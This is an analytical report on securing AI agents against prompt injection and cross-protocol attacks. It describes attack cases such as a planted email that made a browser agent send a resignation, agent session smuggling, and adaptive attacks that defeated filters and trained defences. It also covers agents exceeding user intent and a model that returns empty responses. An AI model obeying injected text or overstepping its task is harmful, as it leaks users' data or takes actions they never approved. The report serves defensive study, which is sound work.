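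Sharing a record marked as public isn't necessarily a mistake. But the label was only the first line of the record, and anyone who can edit a record could add such a line. No attacker did this in the experiment, but Claude's results suggest that a host shouldn't let a model rely on a label in the data to decide what may leave the company. The host should take that permission from a source that outsiders can't edit.

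An earlier experiment by Mahapatra tested the opposite direction. A remote agent returned a message falsely claiming that someone had already approved an action, and the models could then call a tool or stop. In 319 usable trials, including some with an honest message, no model requested a tool that would change anything. The task may have given the models little reason to use such a tool, so this isn't good evidence of resistance. The false message did affect Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in 95% of trials with the honest message but only 25% with the false one. When given the false message, it often ran a read-only diagnostic tool instead of stopping.

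### Is "protocol pivoting" a new kind of attack?

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who reported the request-forgery flaws in MCP servers, gave attacks that cross protocols a name in May 2026. His preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) calls them a "new attack class" in which an attacker gets in through one protocol and uses the trust between protocols to reach something that only another one offers. It describes three forms:

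- An attacker who has influenced an agent through MCP gains more authority when that agent delegates over A2A.
- A malicious agent impersonates a trusted one over A2A and introduces capabilities on the MCP side.
- Text that arrives through one protocol influences what an agent does through another.

The argument for a separate name is that defences usually cover one protocol at a time. An MCP gateway may record a page fetch and an A2A gateway may record a valid delegation, and neither record looks suspicious alone. The second agent may also trust the request because it trusts the first agent. "Pivoting" is an established network security term for using one compromised machine to reach others, so security teams would know to look for a chain of events.

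The argument against calling it a new class is that it is prompt injection with more steps. In Mohiuddin's own June draft, where his name appears as Syed, the sequence starts with an injected instruction. The agent then calls an internal tool and delegates to a second agent, which negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. If the model did not follow the injected instruction, none of the later steps would happen. In the draft, Mohiuddin also uses the more modest phrase "lateral-movement pattern", acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP and recommends further analysis.

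The claim of novelty is also weak because Zheng and Zhang had described the same movement from MCP to A2A in March, two months before the preprint. Mahapatra, who cites both the draft and *AgentRFC*, does not claim to have discovered a new risk. The request-forgery fixes don't support the claim of novelty either, because each concerned a single MCP server, not movement between protocols.

But "prompt injection with more steps" describes the impersonation form less well, because that attack can begin with a false identity. A client that properly authenticates the other agent would stop it, even if the client's model were easy to mislead. "Pivoting" therefore better describes the route an attack takes than a new cause. The extra steps matter to a defender because each handover is another place to stop the attack.

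### The checks at each handover

The original user's identity should be passed along with the task. A signed token can name the user, the assistant and each later agent, and every service in the chain should verify it before acting. A name typed into the message isn't enough, because any agent in the chain could have changed it. When a remote agent asks for a credential, the host should show the user which agent wants it, for which service and for what purpose. If the host can't establish all three, it should refuse the request.

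Permissions should never widen as a task passes from one agent to another. Suppose the employee can open contracts A to E, the assistant can open A to C, and the task concerns only A. The assistant should give the law firm's agent access only to A, and that agent must not be able to give a research agent access to anything more. The law firm's agent may also have permission to open other clients' files, but it must not be able to use that permission for this task. Otherwise, a request from the assistant could turn it into a confused deputy.

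*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes credentials that cover one task and expire when it ends. The design also requires both agents to authenticate and uses signed messages, so an intermediary can't alter a request unnoticed. It records identities on a shared ledger, but a company can issue short-lived credentials without one. Credentials granted during a pause for authorisation should have the same limits. Ghumare notes that the pause itself doesn't permit anything, and that a credential granted during one pause shouldn't be assumed to cover later messages.

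Everything a remote agent returns is untrusted, including its status messages and questions. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described agent session smuggling, an attack in which a malicious agent hides instructions among ordinary replies in an ongoing A2A conversation. A host that checks only the finished artifact would miss these instructions. The host also needs to check questions, since a remote agent can use them to collect information. The law firm's agent has reason to ask which country's law applies, but it has no reason to ask for the employee's mailbox password.

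Even a validly signed artifact can be wrong or unsafe to act on. If the law firm's agent returns a review that recommends paying a deposit to a new bank account, the assistant should present this to the employee as the agent's recommendation and not make the payment. The employee can then read the clause in the original contract and confirm the account with the supplier through a contact the company already has.

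## Choosing defences against injected instructions

A host that checks every handover still has to give its model text that outsiders wrote. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in that text, use filters to detect them, have a person approve the agent's actions, or design the agent so that injected text can do little harm.

| Defence | How it works | What it guarantees | Main cost |
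|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on attacks until it keeps to the user's task | Nothing, but attacks succeed less often | New training as attacks change |
| Filters | Another model looks for attacks in what the agent reads, or for harmful actions | Nothing, but they catch many known attacks | False alarms and extra computing |
| Human approval | A person allows or refuses an action | No covered action runs without consent | Interruptions, and prompts that people stop reading |
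| Design | Ordinary software limits which actions outside text can influence | Some actions can't happen, if the software and its rules are correct | The agent can do fewer tasks |

A guarantee here means protection that holds whatever the attacker writes.

### Training the model to ignore injected text

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model and trains it on the attacks that succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated this for its browser agent:

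1. An attacking model writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on that text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise its text, and may repeat this several times. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks, improves the attacking model over time.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent on the attacks that still work, then starts again.

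One attack planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Other attacks took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In December 2025 OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model trained against the new attacks.

OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read its model's full reasoning, which it doesn't show to users. But it published no success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The update didn't end the problem, since Zenity's attacks on Atlas still worked in August 2026.

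Repeating the search matters because training on a fixed set of attacks gives poor protection against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested the model MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. The model's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the rate rose to 96% when the researchers adapted their attacks to the model. They point out that in image recognition, only training that kept searching for new attacks produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI's loop is closer to this method than training on a fixed set of attacks is.

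Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and in none with GPT-5.5. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that adaptive ones might still work. A model can also have a low rate because it is too weak to carry out many of the attacks. This may explain the 2.1% rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

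Training a model to ignore commands also doesn't teach it to recognise false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compares 935 attacks that used injected instructions with attacks that used false data. The injected instructions worked only 0.2% of the time, even with no added defence. The false data worked 23.1% of the time against one version of CaMeL, a much stricter defence described below.

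### Filters, and what happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. The developers of most had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually after testing against a fixed set of attacks. The team instead let human and automated attackers revise their attacks in response to each defence.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate after attackers adapted |
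|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Tests hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

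More than 500 people competed online to break the defences. Together, they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A company that tests a filter only with automated tools could miss attacks that people would find.

These percentages don't predict how often a real attack will succeed, because the researchers allowed attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, showed them the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. The figures can't be used to rank the defences either, because the tests differed. RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model, and not to stop prompt injection. But the study shows that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of security.

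The filters failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace notes, so stricter filters would also have blocked more legitimate text. The researchers still consider filters useful as one layer of defence, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

A strict filter can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) later reported tests of PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model that already kept the success rate of fixed attacks below 10%. The filter reduced that rate to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by more than a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

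Vague requests were also riskier in the *AutoDojo* tests. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. OpenAI advises users to avoid vague requests, such as asking an agent to review their email and do whatever is needed.

#### Filtering actions as well as text

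A filter can examine what the agent is about to do, which is harder for an attacker to disguise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a system with two filters. One scans files, web pages and tool results, and warns the model of likely injections by adding a note to its context. The other checks actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent has read or the agent's explanations, so neither can persuade it that an action is safe.

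If a web page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the action filter never receives that page. It only has to detect that the user didn't ask to send passwords anywhere. An attacker therefore has to mislead the agent into an action that also looks like part of the user's request. This is better than stacking several detectors that all read the attacker's text, because Nasr and colleagues found they could bypass such detectors together.

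The action filter still makes mistakes. A quick check first flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reviews them. Together they blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The filter also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

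Anthropic made auto mode Claude Code's default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with deliberately malicious actions. Anthropic improved the filter after seeing some of the attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, no attacks worked with auto mode on. But so few worked on the same models without it that the test is weak evidence of how much the filter helped.

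### How carefully people approve actions

Permission prompts are meant to let a person stop harmful actions that the filters miss, but Claude Code users accepted 93% of them in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in August. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them and only 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought, although some of the plans were probably just poor.

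Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's filter, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, however, and people may be more careful than the testers when their own files are at risk. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with repeated prompts wearing people out.

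*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules that users write in advance help stop an agent from overstepping its task. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance.

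People who had to approve every action allowed an average of 40% of the seven actions tested. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would find helpful. Excluding that action, people still allowed 32% of the other six.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group let through about 60% of the out-of-task actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Yan later added participants to this group alone, so the comparison between groups isn't fully randomised. The "never" rules blocked 31 out-of-task actions without needing anyone's attention, although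 people had chosen "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules.

Prompts can also be too unclear for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will delete.

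Approval works best when it is limited to a few important actions and the prompt shows the actual recipient, amount or file. An organisation should block anything the agent never needs to do, so that people don't have to decide whether to approve it when they are tired.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, limits what injected text can do even if a model follows it. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one language model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text, which is left to a second model that has no tools.

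Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with an example in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
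2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and gives it to the reading model, which may return only an email address.
3. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an email. Any value computed from the address keeps that label.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that permits mail only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

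Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads the email, and the program has no step that forwards mail, so the instruction can't cause that. The attacker might still trick the reading model into returning the stranger's address instead of Bob's. With the 2023 design, the reminder would then go to the stranger. CaMeL catches the change at step 4 because the address came from an email and isn't on the list.

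CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing sensible rules and keeping the list up to date. If Bob has a new address, the user has to decide whether it is genuine, and users who face too many such questions go back to approving carelessly. CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the reading model's output is accurate. If the user asks for a summary of the email, the attacker can still falsify the summary.

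CaMeL prevents the text an agent reads from determining its steps, so it doesn't fit some tasks, such as doing whatever a landlord asks in a letter. The planning model can prepare for a few likely requests, like paying rent or arranging a repair, but it can't add a step after the letter arrives.

#### What it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a lead agent divides among specialised agents. Giving every agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because an agent needed a step that became apparent only after it had seen some data. Stronger planning models anticipate more possibilities, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve.

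Those tests didn't use any rules about where data may go. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's rules halved the useful work it did on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rules are the usual reason to choose CaMeL for sensitive data, and an organisation that needs them should expect a larger loss than the 13.4 points.

#### Gaps and later improvements

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. In their example, a lead agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Text planted in the database did not change the plans of the lead agent or the database agent. But the lead agent's request included the summary, and the notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the details to an outsider.

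The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data's labels. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. It works for agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each receives instructions from a single parent. Agents that negotiate as equals, as they can over A2A, would need a further extension.

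**A program's decisions can leak information.** If a program sends an email only when a bank balance is above a certain amount, the email reveals something about the balance even if it doesn't contain the figure. CaMeL tries to track such effects, but Garby and colleagues found that it can miss the influence of a step the program skips. Its retries can also leak a secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's strict mode tracks more of these effects and cut the attack success rate in the false-data tests from 23.1% to zero. That result depended on precise rules, and complete rules are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

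Another proposal is to replace Python as the language for CaMeL's programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even a restricted version of Python makes it hard to check a program's data flows before running it. Garby and colleagues built a small language and gave a computer-checked proof that labels follow the data through every program written in it. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its rules, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. The proof doesn't help if someone labels an untrusted source as trusted.

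**Agents that use a screen.** A mail tool has a clear function, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model prepared in advance for many possible screens. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of a leading model's usual performance.

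An attacker also had more ways to interfere. For example, a fake cookie notice could trigger a branch the planner had written for real notices and send the agent to a malicious site. Rules about data can't easily prevent this, because a click doesn't reveal its purpose. For a browser agent in logged-in accounts, limiting which sites it can read from and write to is currently more practical.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

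CaMeL is designed to support many kinds of task. Many products need only a few, so their developers can use a simpler defence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | What the developer does | What an attacker can still do |
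|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but not read their results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | Has the model fix its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Gives each document to a separate model without tools, which returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for that document |
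| Dual LLM | Lets the planning model handle outside text only through references it can't open | Falsify the text behind a reference |
| Code then execute | Has the model write a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence earlier steps, such as a database search |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only "yes" or "no" when asked if it is an invoice. Ordinary software collects the files marked "yes", and another model emails them to the fixed address. Malicious instructions in a file can get that file sent to the accounts department, but they can't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

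This pattern would not stop a fraudulent invoice from reaching someone who pays it. It protects only the agent's choice of actions, so the accounts department still has to check the bank details.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They advise building agents for particular jobs and restricting them accordingly. A customer service assistant that only links to orders and settings can use an action selector, and its users will hardly notice the restriction. The same restriction would remove much of the appeal of an assistant that people bought to do anything they ask.

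### The Rule of Two

For developers who can't redesign an agent, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. An agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, usually in the form of human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers actions that don't leak data, such as deleting files.

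Meta gives three examples of products that can meet the rule. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it needs confirmation before it books anything and may open only web addresses from trusted sources. A research agent can fill in forms on any site because it runs without the user's logged-in sessions. An internal coding agent can change a company's systems but reads only material from approved authors.

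An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. It might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. It must not regain that ability later in the session, because the web text remains in the model's context and could still influence what the agent does.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed the rule as a sign that hard boundaries were becoming popular. Evoke Security (2025) was more critical. It argued that limiting an email agent to trusted senders makes the agent less useful, while asking for confirmation moves the burden to users, "which we know fails". The approval studies support that criticism, at least where prompts are frequent.

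Meta had already acknowledged that a design could satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirmed an action, and it described the rule as an addition to narrow permissions and other protections. It is also looking at whether AI overseers could take over some approvals. That would make supervision less tiring, but the protection would again depend on a model's judgment.

Deciding what counts as "untrusted" is also difficult. A friend's email account is trustworthy until someone breaks into it, and a colleague may paste a stranger's text into a shared document. The rule therefore works only as well as the method for deciding which text is safe. When in doubt, it is better to treat a source as untrusted and remove one of the other two properties.

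### Can prompt injection be fixed?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects prompt injection to remain a risk. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model. He recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, and monitoring for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

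OpenAI also expects prompt injection to persist, and compares it to scams aimed at people. But the company hopes to make attacks so difficult and expensive that users can trust an agent as they would a capable, security-conscious colleague. On this view, an agent can be worth using even if it is sometimes fooled, just as companies employ people who occasionally fall for a scam.

Willison and the designers of the six patterns put more faith in architecture. Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. A simple calculation shows why a low rate may not be enough. Suppose each malicious email has a 0.1% chance of working, and the chances are independent. If an attacker sends 1,000 of them, the probability that at least one works is:

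1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent. A thousand copies of the same email might all fail, while an attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often than the formula predicts. A company can also block a sender after a few attempts. Even so, an attack success rate that seems negligible for one email can be too high for an agent that reads thousands.

Others expect models themselves to become robust enough. In November 2025 mbgsec wrote that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed. Their best evidence is that many attacks that worked in 2025 now almost always fail against the newest models. But Anthropic itself says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and the false-data results suggest that attackers will switch to methods that use no instructions.

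Part of the disagreement is about what it means to fix prompt injection. Better training may well make it rare enough for everyday tasks, but can't show that no injected instruction will ever succeed. Someone needs that assurance before giving an agent unsupervised control of a company's payments. Architecture can provide it for specific actions, although it makes some useful tasks impossible and can't stop an attacker from misleading the agent about facts.

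The evidence so far favours the NCSC's advice to plan for some successful injections. David C also passes on a useful rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the access the user would give that stranger.

### Matching defences to the possible harm

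The right combination of defences depends mainly on how much harm a successful injection could do. Most commercial agents come with training and filters, which may be enough when the possible harm is small. As the possible harm grows, more of the protection should come from limits that still work when the model is wrong. For example, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. No study has established exact thresholds, so the levels below are a starting point.

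| Possible harm | Example | Limits by design | Training and filters | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: wrong answers or wasted time | Comparing fares on public websites | No private data or logged-in accounts | Main defence | Not needed, but the user checks the answer |
| Medium: a limited leak, or changes the user can undo | Sorting email and drafting replies | Rule of Two; no sending, or only to known recipients | A well-trained model, plus filters on text and actions | For each new recipient, with the address and full message shown |
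| High: large payments, lost accounts, leaked customer records or permanent deletion | Paying invoices or changing production systems | Fixed actions, or a CaMeL-style plan with data rules; spending and access limits enforced outside the agent | Extra layers only | For every consequential action, by someone who checks the details with an independent source |

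## Testing a deployment and responding to attacks

After choosing its defences, an organisation still has to test how well they work with its own tools and accounts. Published test results are a useful start, but a low attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how the testers measured it.

### Reading a security test

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of auto mode, Claude Code's filter for risky actions. In the first, which Anthropic commissioned, an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The results are compatible because the firm measured how the agent handled a broad set of scenarios, while Rehberger measured how it handled one attack that a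 specialist had prepared for it.

Five questions help a reader work out what a test measured:

- What can the attacker do? A stranger who can only send an email has fewer options than someone who runs a tool server. The test attacker should have at least the access that a real outsider would have.
- How many attempts does the attacker get? One figure may describe a single attempt, and another the chance of any success in 200.
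- Do the attacks change after they fail? Defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack have failed against attackers who adapted.
- Which safeguards are on? Some figures cover the model alone. Others include filters or approval prompts that the reader's own host may lack.
- How much ordinary work does the agent still complete? An agent that refuses everything has a perfect security score.

The security company Reco found an example of the last problem. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned almost the same safety score in its tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time. Opus 4.8 usually told the user that it had found a planted instruction and explained why it wouldn't follow it. An empty response also stops the attack, but the user gets no answer and no warning. Reco's tests were full of attacks, so the figure doesn't show how often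 Fable 5 would return an empty response during normal work.

A safeguard can also pass a test without having to block anything. In the earlier of Mahapatra's two experiments, a check outside the model blocked any unapproved action that would change data. An audit of all 640 trials found no violations, but no model had tried to make such a change. Testers can avoid this problem with a positive control, in which they make the forbidden request themselves and confirm that the safeguard stops it.

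### The effect of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. The probability rises quickly even when a single attempt rarely works:

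| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula underestimates the chance of compromise when attackers learn from their failures and overestimates it when an agent is weak in some situations and strong in others. Suppose an attack always works against half of the agents in a test and never works against the rest. Half of the agents will be compromised however many times the attacker tries, but the formula uses the average success rate of 50% and predicts that five attempts will compromise 97% of them.

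Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show this effect. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts were independent, the figure without safeguards would be nearly 100%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

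Estimating the success rate of a first attempt from the 200-attempt figure is also misleading. If the attempts had been independent, a 78.6% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would imply a rate of 0.8% per attempt, far below the 17.8% that Anthropic measured for the first attempt. A buyer needs both figures because a company that blocks a sender after one suspicious message faces a different risk from one that lets the sender keep trying.

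Attacks on copies of the same agent also tend to succeed or fail together. If a company gives 1,000 employees the same model with the same tools, one email sent to all of them may fail everywhere or succeed in hundreds of mailboxes. The chance of at least one success is then lower than the formula predicts, but a successful attack does more damage.

### What a result of zero can show

A deployment may still be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, all n attempts would fail only about 5% of the time.

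For the 720 runs of the commissioned auto mode test, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent samples. Mahapatra, whose experiment also repeated each scenario, therefore based conclusions on the number of scenarios, not trials. Counting each of the 72 auto mode scenarios once raises the limit to 3/72, or about 4%.

Even the higher limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. It gives no information about a different attack, such as Rehberger's.

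### Results for recent models

AI developers publish many of their own security results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. A card may contain several prompt injection figures, and the best one is often not the relevant one for a connected agent.

In results OpenAI published on October 7, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model, and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the previous generation. The indirect figure is the more relevant one for an agent connected to a mailbox.

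Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Before relying on these figures, a reader should check whether they measure the share of attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. If 0.41% is the share of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of at least one success, compared with 0.41% if it is the share of scenarios.

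A model can also lead on one test and not on others. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between two of Anthropic's earlier models.

Independent testers can run several companies' models under the same conditions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* starts with tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks modelled on ones the company has found in real products. An attack might try to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. PromptArmor ran each case five times, with every model set to medium effort.

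| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4% to 95.4% |

The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test doesn't establish which is more resistant. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be chance, and it supports OpenAI's statement that Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than the older model. The list doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released in November.

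PromptArmor sells services for managing AI risk, so it benefits when tests reveal danger. It tested models in its own set-up, and a customer's host may add or remove protections. Its figures can't be compared with those from system cards. For example, the tests that gave 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 used different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts, so the results do not mean that the newer model is 24 times as vulnerable.

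### Benchmarks for MCP and A2A

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. It measures how often attacks succeed and how much work the agent completes. Its attacks arrive in tool results, such as an email or a web page. AgentDojo came out before MCP, so it doesn't test what happens when the tools come from an attacker.

Newer benchmarks test the protocols more directly:

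| Benchmark | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | 12 attack types, including poisoned definitions, name collisions and false error messages, with real tools running over MCP | Weaknesses in the host or transport, and work passed over A2A |
| MCPSecBench | 17 attack types against users, clients, transport and servers, tested in real host applications | How much useful work defences cost, and work passed over A2A |
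| A2ASecBench | Six attacks on how agents find one another and handle tasks, paired with ordinary tasks | Tool servers reached over MCP |

MCP Security Bench is the best of these for comparing models, because it combines security and usefulness in one score:

share of tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and follows 10% of the attacks scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An agent that refuses everything scores zero, even though no attack succeeds. But the combined score weights every attack equally, so a company that handles payments should also look at the task completion rate and the attack success rate separately.

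The benchmark's 2025 results suggested that more capable models were more vulnerable, since they were better at using tools and following instructions. That pattern may no longer hold, because some of the most capable models were the hardest to attack in PromptArmor's tests.

MCPSecBench is more useful for choosing a host application. In its tests, more than 85% of the attack types compromised at least one platform. An attack type counted if it succeeded even once on one platform, so this figure isn't an attack success rate for any single product.

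No benchmark in the table follows an attack from an MCP tool to an A2A agent. According to Mahapatra, earlier safety benchmarks also miss such attacks because they test each protocol in isolation. They also don't cover an agent working in the user's logged-in browser. An organisation that uses these combinations has to test them itself.

### Attacks seen in use

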